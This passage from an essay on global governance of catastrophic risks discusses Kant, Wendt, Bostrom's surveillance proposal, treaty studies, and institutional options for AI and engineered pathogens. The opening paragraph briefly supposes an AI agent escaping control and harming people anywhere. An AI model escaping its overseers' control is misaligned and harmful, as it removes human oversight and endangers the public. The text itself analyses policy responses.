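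The argument for a small group is stronger when the task is to stop a dangerous model before its release. Only those who control the model can do that, and waiting for every state to agree would be reckless. The argument is much weaker when the task is to decide who should have access to AI, which risks are worth taking and who should pay for the damage. Even on safety, the small group needs others to some extent. Taiwan and the Netherlands are essential to the chip supply, victims of an escaped agent may be anywhere, and cheaper computing could eventually let many more countries train dangerous models. Brookings lists extension to other countries among the issues that the American-Chinese dialogue still has to address.

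## Proposals for a world authority strong enough to protect everyone

The United States and China can end their dialogue on AI whenever they like, just as the United States left the Paris Agreement and the WHO. A world authority that governments could not leave would remove this weakness, but they would also be stuck with it if it went wrong. Philosophers were arguing about this trade-off long before the campaigns for world government in the 1940s.

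### Kant's league of states

The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant made his proposal in *On Perpetual Peace* (1795; English translation by Ian Johnston, 2012). He thought that independent states, like people without a government, are in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, because any of them may attack at any time. He thought they need three things to get out of it.

- Every state should have a republican constitution, by which Kant means a representative government that separates making laws from carrying them out. Citizens who have to fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start one, whereas a king who owns his state gives up none of his banquets or hunting.
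- Free states should form a league to protect one another's freedom. It could start around one powerful republic and grow, but it would have no power to coerce its members.
- Countries should not treat peaceful foreign visitors as enemies, though they may turn them away if this does not kill them.

Kant's league of states is his second choice. He writes that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom and accept enforceable laws, as individuals have, and so form a growing state of nations that would finally include everyone. But states do not want this, so he settles for a "negative surrogate", a league that holds back war without ever removing the danger.

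He also expected that if one power absorbed all the others, its laws would weaken as its territory grew, until it became a "soulless despotism" and collapsed into anarchy. He therefore preferred separate states, even at the risk of war.

*Approaching Perpetual Peace* (Kleingeld, 2004) argues that Kant wanted a league of states as a step towards a world federation that could enforce its laws, and objected only to forcing states to join. Many other readers conclude that he rejected world government altogether or contradicted himself. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant thinks that even a bad state is an improvement for people without a government, because they have no legal order to lose. But states already have laws of their own. In a forced union the strongest state would set the terms, and it could abolish the self-government of freer countries. Even a well-meaning conqueror would be making a decision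 that belongs to the people it conquered.

Critics object that a league without power over its members is no better than none. The European Union is some evidence against them, since its members joined voluntarily and then accepted laws that courts enforce. But it took an unusual group of countries to do this, and Kant gives no reason to expect the rest of the world to follow by any particular date.

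### Wendt's five stages

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that states will end up in a world state whether or not they intend to. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guesses that it will arrive within a hundred years, though his argument does not depend on the date.

Hobbes thought that individuals need a common ruler because even a weak person can kill a strong one, but that states can manage without a ruler because they are harder to destroy. Wendt, following Daniel Deudney, argues that nuclear missiles have largely removed this difference, and adds that arms races keep making weapons more destructive. But he doubts that fear is enough to create a world state, because nuclear powers can deter one another and may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. Even governments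 that would all be safer under a common authority may not trust one another enough to set one up.

Wendt therefore adds Hegel's struggle for recognition. People want others to accept them as independent persons with rights, and some will risk their lives for it. A master can force a slave to acknowledge him, but he gains little because he despises the slave's opinion, and the slave will resist when he can. Wendt concludes that only equal recognition is stable in the long run. He applies this to nations as well as individuals, and describes five stages.

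1. In a system of states, nobody has any rights against anybody else. States conquer one another or wear one another out, and conquered peoples revolt.
2. In a society of states, governments respect one another's sovereignty but may still fight limited wars. These become more destructive, and people object to dying in them.
3. In a world society, states settle their disputes peacefully. But if one of them turns aggressive, the others have no duty to help its victims.
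4. Under collective security, all states defend any state that comes under attack. Each can still leave, rearm and stop recognising the others.
5. A world state takes away that option by enforcing everyone's recognition.

Powerful states have the least reason to take the last step, since they can already protect themselves. Wendt replies that destructive weapons will spread to smaller states and to groups like al-Qaeda, and that smaller states may merge into new rivals. He argues that great powers would eventually find it safer to share an enforceable legal order than to keep holding everyone else off.

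A world state would also have no outsider to recognise it. Wendt answers that its citizens and member nations could recognise it, and it could recognise them in return, because a whole is different from its parts. It could also define itself against its own past, as Germany partly does against the Nazi state, though Wendt admits that the past cannot literally recognise anybody. Abizadeh gives a similar reply to people who think every "us" needs a "them".

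An essay on the site of the World Government Research Network complains that people in Wendt's world state would have nothing to devote themselves to or sacrifice themselves for. That seems too gloomy, since people already devote themselves to their children, their religion or their work without needing anyone to fight. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (Shannon and Wendt, 2005), Vaughn Shannon made the more serious objection that human choice keeps a world state from being inevitable. Wendt thinks people can choose how and how soon a world state forms, but not whether it does. In a talk at Hiram College, Wendt (2015) still held that a world state was inevitable.

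His prediction is hard to disprove, because he allows for setbacks of any length and expects two steps forward to follow each step back eventually. He thinks that even if Germany and its allies had conquered the world in the 1940s, they would only have delayed the process. He also compares it to the growth of an embryo, which becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts it. People who worry about global catastrophic risk are worried about this kind of interruption, such as an engineered plague that kills most people in sixty years when a world state was not due for a hundred.

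### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot uninvent a technology once they have drawn it, and Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck.

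Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery would have been enough. Governments could not have kept this secret for long, and they could hardly have confiscated all the glass and metal in the world. Sooner or later, some of the few people who would like to destroy a city would have done it.

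Bostrom hypothesises that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, now about 1.2 billion, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features.

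- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and governments have very different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could then lead to disaster.

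| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made of glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause it | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation |
| 2b | Very many people gain from actions that each do slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
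| 0 | Everyone agrees to use a technology that has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

He suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could belong to type 2a if the leading developer had to choose between releasing a system before it was safe and losing its lead to a less careful rival.

Bostrom considers milder remedies before turning to a stronger authority. Stopping all invention would be a catastrophe, though slowing dangerous research and speeding up protective research could buy time. Making people less destructive would help little against type 1 risks. He estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because a handful of them, or even one, may be enough to cause it.

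That leaves policing and global governance. To prevent type 1 disasters, states would have to catch people while they were still preparing. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to AI software and, if something looks suspicious, to a human officer. The tags would cost 140 dollars a year per person, less than 1 percent of world output. They would not restrain governments, so preventing type 2a disasters would require an authority over states. Some type 1 dangers would require both policing and global governance, because a country that rejected the tags to protect its citizens' privacy might harbour the person who releases a virus that kills billions.

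Bostrom doubts that people can wait until they see the danger before building a surveillance system. A blogger could publish instructions for mass destruction at any time, and governments may need decades to agree on a treaty. The system might therefore have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which somebody might one day switch on.

He does not say whether such powers would be good on balance or whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018), a reply to an early version, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

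Universal surveillance would also have to be almost perfect to protect against the worst weapons. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder if it were easy and nothing could deter them. In today's world that would be over 8,000 people, and a system that caught 99.9 percent of them would miss about eight. Civilisation would probably survive if each of the eight destroyed a city, but the system would have failed if each could release a plague that killed billions. Universal surveillance is therefore most useful against weapons of intermediate power.

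### Existential security and its critics

Nathan Sears, who attributed the failure of international control in 1946 to rivalry between great powers, proposed a less drastic framework. In *Existential Security* (2020), he argues that security policy should put humanity's survival first. Governments now mostly practise national security, which protects the state. Some also speak of human security, which protects individuals from dangers like hunger and violence.

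Existential security would protect humankind as a whole, including later generations, from "anthropogenic existential threats". These are dangers that people create and that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. They include nuclear war but not asteroid strikes. States and global institutions would share the work, according to a summary of Sears's article, so the proposal does not require a world state. They would rely on their own capabilities, mutual restraint, and resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from a disaster.

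Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with making the field think about what it means by security, but they distrust the result. They point out that people who spoke for humanity or civilisation have often excluded others, for instance by classing them as savages. Like Malm and Hornborg, they think talk of "humanity" hides inequalities. Somebody has to decide what humanity needs, and they fear it will be a "global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states. Schmitt had the same suspicion of anyone who invokes humanity.

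They also think that Sears treats risks too much like threats. A missile in flight is a threat because it is close and everyone knows what harm it will do. The chance that one of today's biology students will some day misuse a laboratory technique is a risk, and it never goes away completely. Emergency measures against a missile can end once the missile is gone, but if governments may also take such measures against risks, the emergency need never end and might be used to control almost any activity.

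This objection counts more against Bostrom, who proposes surveillance of everyone, than against Sears, who also wants restraint and resilience. A government can stockpile masks against the risk of a pandemic without suspending anyone's rights. Hobson and Corry accept that security policy may help countries prepare for distant risks. Bostrom could reply that, with some technologies, it may be too late to respond by the time a risk becomes a threat.

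In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a related criticism of researchers who study existential risk. They argue that influential work in the field rests on moral views most people do not share and can encourage dangerous countermeasures. They want a more diverse field and democratic control over its recommendations. According to Hobson and Corry, Cremer and Kemp single out Bostrom's paper because it would justify extraordinary measures against the mere possibility of a threat.

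Bostrom's argument supports stopping only what a very large majority strongly disapproves of, such as destroying a city. But he also writes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a single superpower could impose the solution on everybody else. Cremer and Kemp are right that a philosopher cannot settle this for the world, but it is less clear which public should. The surveys that found majority support for a democratic world government did not include questions about wearing cameras.

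### A tyranny without neighbours

The evils committed in creating a world authority could outweigh its benefits, a worry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces to Rousseau. Others worry more about what the authority would become once established.

People living under a national tyranny can see that life is better elsewhere and may escape to a neighbouring country, and foreign armies may defeat the regime. A world tyranny would face none of these checks. Bostrom accepts that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

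Wendt replies that a world state based on force alone would not last, since its subjects would keep struggling for recognition. He also thinks the present system is despotic in its own way, and asks who the United States answers to for the civilians it killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. That is a fair question, but his confidence that tyrannies fall is harder to share. People who overthrew past tyrants could usually meet in secret. They could not do so under the system of tags that Bostrom proposes for stopping lone killers, so that system might also stop people from overthrowing a despot.

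Bostrom suggests dividing control of the surveillance among several independent bodies, all of which would have to agree before anyone could use it. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might well accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Both points are sensible, but the bodies would have to stay independent for as long as the system existed, which no government can guarantee.

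According to an essay for the World Government Research Network, the political theorist Luis Cabrera objects that building global security institutions quickly would probably lead some regions to try to break away, and that the institutions would probably repress them. Wendt says that a world state would treat secession as a crime rather than as a political matter.

### Restraint without a world state

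Deudney, whose work on nuclear weapons Wendt uses, would like to avoid this danger altogether. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney 2024) describes a long debate about what political order the bomb requires. Some strategists see the bomb as one more weapon and want better forces. Others rely on deterrence and use arms control to make deterrence safer. More radical thinkers argue that survival requires a different world order, but they disagree about whether it should be a world state, because some fear that a world state would become totalitarian.

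In a 2016 interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Daniel Deudney explains why he does not expect a world state. In the past, states usually formed when one group conquered the others or several groups united against an outsider. Nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy a rival but hard to conquer one, and there is nobody outside the earth to unite against. He therefore proposes a world government without a world state, in which countries bind one another with increasingly strong restraints and make their weapons fewer and slower to use. He calls such an order "negarchy", according to a Carnegie Council review of his book *Bounding Power*. It differs from anarchy, where nobody has authority, and from hierarchy, where some people command the rest.

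For example, one measure from the book would have a global agency hold part of the codes needed to launch each country's nuclear weapons and release that part only under agreed conditions. The agency could then prevent a launch but not order one, and a tyrant who took it over would have no missiles of his own to fire.

Craig (2019), who compares this approach with proposals for a world state, objects that Deudney's order would be a peace on American terms and that illiberal nuclear powers would reject it. The Soviet Union was illiberal and still agreed to limit its missiles during the Cold War, which suggests that Craig is only partly right. But neither the Soviet Union nor the United States ever gave a foreign agency a share of its launch codes. The two largest nuclear powers have moved further from such an arrangement now that New START has ended.

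Deudney had become less hopeful by 2016. He had thought that the use of a nuclear weapon would shock governments into reform, but now feared that it might start another arms race. His approach also suits some dangers better than others. A few states own all the nuclear weapons, so restraints on those states can cover the whole problem. But even perfect restraints between governments would not keep them safe if anyone could make a plague at home.

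### Two probabilities that nobody knows

The choice between these positions depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is without a strong authority, and how likely the authority is to become a lasting tyranny. Suppose that such an authority would prevent four fifths of catastrophes over the next century, that a tyranny would be as bad as a catastrophe, and, for simplicity, that the two never happen together.

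| Chance of catastrophe without the authority | Chance of catastrophe with it | Chance of tyranny with it | Total chance of disaster with it | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5% | 5.4% | No authority |
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 7% | Authority |
| 10% | 2% | 20% | 22% | No authority |
| 30% | 6% | 20% | 26% | Authority |

Two people who disagree only about whether the chance of catastrophe is 2 or 10 percent should reach opposite conclusions about the authority. So should two people who agree on 10 percent but disagree about whether the chance of tyranny is 5 or 20 percent. If mutual restraint halved the chance of catastrophe and carried no risk of tyranny, it would be safer than the authority in all four cases. In the fourth, the total risk would be 15 percent under restraint and 26 percent under the authority. The authority would be safer only if catastrophe were likely and tyranny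 were unlikely. If the chances were 30 and 5 percent, for instance, the total risk would be 11 percent under the authority and 15 percent under restraint.

Nobody knows the chance of catastrophe, even for nuclear war, which people have studied for eighty years. Bostrom cites an estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war. He also cites the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the danger was always very small. Both sides are explaining the same fact, that no such war happened. Deudney calls the question "essentially unanswerable". Technologies that do not exist yet lack even a record of near misses.

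The chance of tyranny is no easier to estimate, because nobody has ever run a world government. The thousands of national governments are a poor guide, since all of them had neighbours and none could watch everyone at once. The chance would also depend on who built the authority and how. A federation that democracies joined freely over a century would probably be safer than one that a frightened superpower imposed in a year. People also disagree about how bad tyranny would be compared with a catastrophe. Someone who thinks it only a quarter as bad, perhaps because it might end one day, would prefer the authority in the third case too.

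Some measures lower the first probability without raising the second very much. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Governments could also track dangerous materials and check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. He warns that such measures would cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

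## What the cases have in common and what that implies for institutions

Even a measure as narrow as monitoring companies that make DNA needs an institution to adopt and enforce it, and which institution could do this depends on the danger. The five dangers examined so far differ in at least seven ways that might explain how well governments have handled them.

| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone layer | Climate | Pandemics | AI |
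|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose consent is needed** | Two states at first, nine now | A few producers, later nearly every country | About five big emitters, later most others | Every country for surveillance, a few for vaccines | Two states and a handful of companies |
| **Cost of restraint** | Perhaps national survival | Low | High and uneven | Low for reporting, high for sharing scarce doses | Profits and a possible lead |
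| **Substitutes** | None that governments trust as much | Good for most uses | Good for electricity, poorer for steel and flights | None for early warning | None for the strongest models |
| **Checking compliance** | Easy for silos, hard for hidden plants | Fairly easy, from the air | Fairly easy for national totals | Hard if a government hides an outbreak | Hard, with immature methods |
| **Rivalry** | Military, extreme | Commercial, mild | Economic | Competition for vaccines | Military and economic |
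| **Enforcement** | Security Council, subject to veto | Limits on trade | Almost none | None | National and EU law only |
| **Who spoke for humanity** | Physicists, Baruch, protesters | Chemists | Scientists, island states, protesters | WHO, vaccine campaigners | Scientists, petitioners, some company heads |
| **Result so far** | Fewer warheads, no abolition | Production nearly over | Emissions not yet falling | Smallpox gone, COVID-19 vaccines shared late | No binding limits between states |

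The number of governments that must agree does little by itself to explain which efforts succeeded. Two superpowers failed to agree on the bomb in 1946, whereas nearly every country gave up CFCs. Having scientists speak for humanity doesn't explain it either, since they raised the alarm in all five cases, though they may still have been indispensable. In IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, one of the chemists who first warned about CFCs recalls that they went to politicians and journalists because they saw no other way to get society to act. Climate scientists have done the same for decades with less success.

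Catching cheats also matters less than one might expect, and it matters most when a cheat could win before anyone noticed. Researchers can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, but this has not made governments cut them. A monitoring station on a Hawaiian volcano first detected the illegal CFC-11, according to NRDC's *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky* (2025), and emissions after 2012 were 25 percent above the average for the previous decade. Scientists did not report this until 2018. The ozone layer could survive such a delay, but a country might not survive six years of a rival's secret weapons programme.

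Two other features fit the results better: how much restraint costs the governments whose consent matters, and whether a rival gains when they hold back. Giving up CFCs and fighting smallpox were both cheap, and neither gave a rival an advantage. Cutting emissions has been expensive, even where no rival would gain much. With nuclear weapons and AI, each side fears that the other will pull ahead if it holds back.

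The ozone treaty also had the strongest enforcement, but this may be partly due to its other advantages, since governments readily accept penalties for breaking a promise that costs them little to keep.

Five cases are too few to show which features made the difference. Even if each of the seven features could take only two values, there would be 128 combinations, and at most five of them appear in the table. The ozone layer differs from the climate in almost every row, so comparing the two cannot show which feature mattered. The cases are also not independent, because the negotiators in Kyoto were trying to repeat what had worked in Montreal.

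### What 224 studies found

Steven Hoffman, a Canadian scholar of global health law, and his colleagues examined a much larger sample in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that over ten years they searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties statistically.

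These studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, so the team compared them by converting each estimate into a Z-statistic, the estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable effect overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

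For treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared four ways of holding governments to their promises: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort, except on trade and finance.

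That goes further than the evidence. A Z-statistic shows how confidently researchers can tell an effect from zero, and a small effect measured precisely can score higher than a large one measured roughly. The effect of a treaty that every country has joined, such as the Montreal Protocol, is also hard to measure because no outsiders are left for comparison. Poirier and Hoffman allow that some treaties may lack good studies, which does not mean they failed.

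The finding on enforcement is open to the same doubt as the ozone case, because governments may put penalties mainly into treaties they already mean to keep. But the team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included a comparison by enforcement, so they did not find the result by trying one comparison after another. The plan did count "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement, however.

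Studies of individual treaties have found different results. Ten years after countries ratified a 1985 protocol on sulphur dioxide, their emissions were on average 22 percent lower than a statistical estimate of what they would have been without it. The protocol had no serious penalties. But a similar study of Kyoto and Paris found no detectable effect after accounting for the fact that the countries making commitments were often likely to cut emissions anyway.

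Negotiators cannot simply add enforcement, either. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains why trade agreements are easier to enforce than human rights agreements. If one country breaks its promise to lower tariffs, the injured country can raise its own. A country whose neighbour tortures prisoners cannot respond in kind, because it would gain nothing by torturing its own. Disarmament depends more on inspection, but *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical plants cannot punish violations, only report them to the Security Council, which deadlocked over Syria's use of chemical weapons.

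### A scientific panel

A panel of scientists is most useful when people cannot see a danger or when governments disagree about how serious it is. *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) finds that lock-in affects civilian technologies as well as nuclear weapons, which is a reason to set up a panel early. Governments struggle to agree on rules while nobody knows who will benefit, and later they may tighten the rules but seldom change their substance much. A panel cannot remove either obstacle, but it might shorten the period of uncertainty enough for governments to act before the technology becomes entrenched.

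A panel needs a public that trusts scientists and notices when a government ignores them, but this public does not have to be worldwide. American consumers who stopped buying spray cans had more influence on CFCs than the same number of people elsewhere would have.

Scientific panels fail when the dispute is about who should pay, because measurement cannot settle that question. Governments have had a panel on the climate since 1988, and better evidence has not ended their quarrel over money. Governments can also put off a decision by asking for another report.

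### A club of decisive states

If a few states control a danger, they can negotiate without the rest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed AI treaties, finds that many would create a worldwide agency, but some proposals describe a treaty between two states as more feasible in the short term. The treaty studies give some support to negotiating in small groups. Poirier and Hoffman report weaker effects for treaties negotiated in larger forums, possibly because negotiators water down the text until everyone can accept it.

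A club depends little on a global public. It mainly needs voters in its member countries to accept the deal, though foreign protests may help, as they did with the 1963 test ban.

A club of rivals can fail because its members cannot check whether the others are complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reviews methods such as tracking AI chips and finds that most are not ready. Some need years of work that must be done in sequence, so extra money cannot speed them up much. Governments should therefore start this work before deciding whether they want a treaty. Reliable methods might also make them more willing to sign one.

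A club can also neglect everyone outside it. *Navigating Hurdles*, a review of the pandemic talks, notes that rich countries that had stockpiled vaccines spent two years opposing a proposal by India and South Africa to waive intellectual property rights.

### A treaty with trade measures

Trade limits suit dangers that come from traded goods, especially if safe substitutes exist. They could apply to shipments of AI chips, but not to a model's weights.

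The threat of losing trade also works only if that trade is worth more to a country than what it saves by staying out. In the earlier example with 100 countries, the last outsider joined because staying out would have cost it 9.9 in trade and saved it only 2.5. If each broken trade link cost 0.02 instead of 0.1, that country would lose 1.98 and still save 2.5, so it would stay out even though every other country had joined.

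This kind of treaty needs consumers who will put up with higher prices, and people in poorer countries who see the limits as fair. A country can prepare by taxing the dangerous product at home. Rooper (2024) draws lessons from the American taxes on ozone-depleting chemicals for designing a fee on carbon-intensive imports.

Trade measures fail when a large economy stays outside the agreement and retaliates. Few governments would have started a trade war over refrigerators, but some might over steel or oil.

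### The UN emergency platform

Some disasters are too broad for any one specialised agency to handle. COVID-19 was a health crisis that also closed schools, ports and factories. In September 2021 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an "Emergency Platform" for such events, and he set out the details in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023).

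The General Assembly would give the secretary-general standing authority to convene the platform whenever a "complex global shock" struck, meaning an event that severely disrupts life for much of the world's population and affects several sectors. His list of possible shocks included pandemics, cyberattacks, accidents in outer space and the release of a biological agent. He would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and scientists, and press them to keep the promises they made. The platform would be a set of procedures to activate in a crisis rather than a permanent body.

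Governments were then negotiating the Pact for the Future, a declaration they adopted in September 2024. *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Peter Hoffman, 2024) shows how the proposal changed from draft to draft.

- In January, the draft encouraged the secretary-general to write the procedures and convene a platform when a shock occurred.
- In May, it specified that each platform would last for a limited time.
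- In July, it added the principle of national consent and ruled out any interference with the Security Council.
- In August, it asked him only to present procedures for governments to consider, and it stated that an armed conflict would not by itself count as a shock.

The passage on shocks in the final text of the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024) asks the secretary-general to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response "within existing authorities", and does not mention platforms.

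Some governments feared for their sovereignty. Other critics thought the platform would duplicate existing agencies, or was unnecessary because the secretary-general could already convene whomever he liked. Poorer countries had reason to suspect that a crisis would count as global only once it hurt rich ones. Critics also pointed out that the plan came with no new money. Peter Hoffman notes that some of these objections contradict each other. For example, a meeting without money or powers could hardly threaten a government's sovereignty.

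Most of what survived is preparation. The progress page for the United Nations' *Action 54(a)* lists an internal task team and a short paper as completed, and consultations with governments as planned for the end of 2025. The UN has also been short of cash. Toda Peace Institute's *From Reform to Reinvention* reports that the United States owes the UN billions of dollars and that the secretary-general warned reserves might run out by mid-2026.

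An emergency platform would suit a sudden shock that hits many sectors at once. It would work only if the public paid attention long enough to make governments keep the promises they made at a televised meeting. It would do little about slow dangers like climate change, and it could not prevent a catastrophe, because the secretary-general could convene it only after the damage had begun.

### A citizens' chamber

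Some disputes are about which risks are worth taking and who should bear them. Experts have no special authority on those questions, and governments answer only to their own people. A chamber of citizens, elected or chosen by lot, could consider those questions on behalf of people not represented by any of the states that decide the outcome.

The chamber would need more from a global public than any other institution considered here. People would have to know it existed and accept its decisions even when they lost. Without that, governments could safely ignore it, as they have ignored the climate assemblies. If it had real power but little public acceptance, the losing countries would probably refuse to comply.

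The Pact for the Future provides no way to create such a chamber at the UN. It promises civil society and other groups a chance to take part "while preserving the intergovernmental character of the Organization". A chamber might work better if it were attached to a smaller body. An American-Chinese agreement on AI, for example, could oblige both governments to answer questions from citizens of other countries, though those citizens would have no vote.

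### Choosing for engineered pathogens

An engineered pathogen is a virus or bacterium that someone has altered, for instance to spread more easily. Nobody has shown that one has caused a pandemic, though some people suspect that COVID-19 began in a laboratory. Governing this danger involves several tasks with different features, so no single institution suits all of them.

One task is to stop governments from making biological weapons. As with nuclear weapons, rivals distrust one another, and a vaccine laboratory looks much like a weapons laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned these weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme while it was a member. Negotiations on inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The great powers would have to settle this among themselves, and they are unlikely to do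 so soon. Governments do have some reason for restraint, because a contagious weapon could also kill their own people.

Another task is to keep individuals and small groups from obtaining dangerous DNA. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, many of which compare each order with a list of known pathogens. Members of a voluntary consortium that screens orders have claimed to hold about 80 percent of the market. That share doesn't measure how much screening reduces the danger, because an attacker can go to the remaining companies. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that suppliers in unregulated countries could become safe havens. It argues that governments need no new treaty because they could clarify that the Biological Weapons Convention and the binding Security Council Resolution 1540 already require screening, though it expects agreement on this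 to be hard to reach.

In the table's terms, this task looks more like protecting the ozone layer. Screening is cheap, honest customers get the same product from a company that screens, and a limited number of countries host most of the suppliers. Those countries could start as a club, require screening at home, and forbid their laboratories to buy from foreign companies that do not screen. A supplier that refused to screen would lose nearly all its customers, since very few people want DNA for an attack. Helping suppliers in poorer countries install screening software would cost little. Inspectors could check compliance by placing disguised orders for dangerous sequences.

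This would not stop a government that supplied an attacker, or someone skilled enough to assemble a virus from short, harmless-looking pieces, so governments would also need to detect outbreaks early, which again depends on every country. If an attack succeeded, WHO would deal with the disease, and something like the emergency platform could help with the food shortages and closed ports.

A scientific panel could keep the list of dangerous sequences up to date, but it could not publish everything it knew without helping attackers, so the public would have to trust the panel more than it trusts climate scientists. A citizens' chamber could help decide whether research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them is worth the risk to people outside the country that funds it.

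The choice also depends on timing. Companies already sell machines that let a laboratory make DNA on its own bench. Today's machines have limits. But if better ones become common before governments require screening software in them, inspectors will have to check thousands of laboratories instead of a modest number of suppliers.
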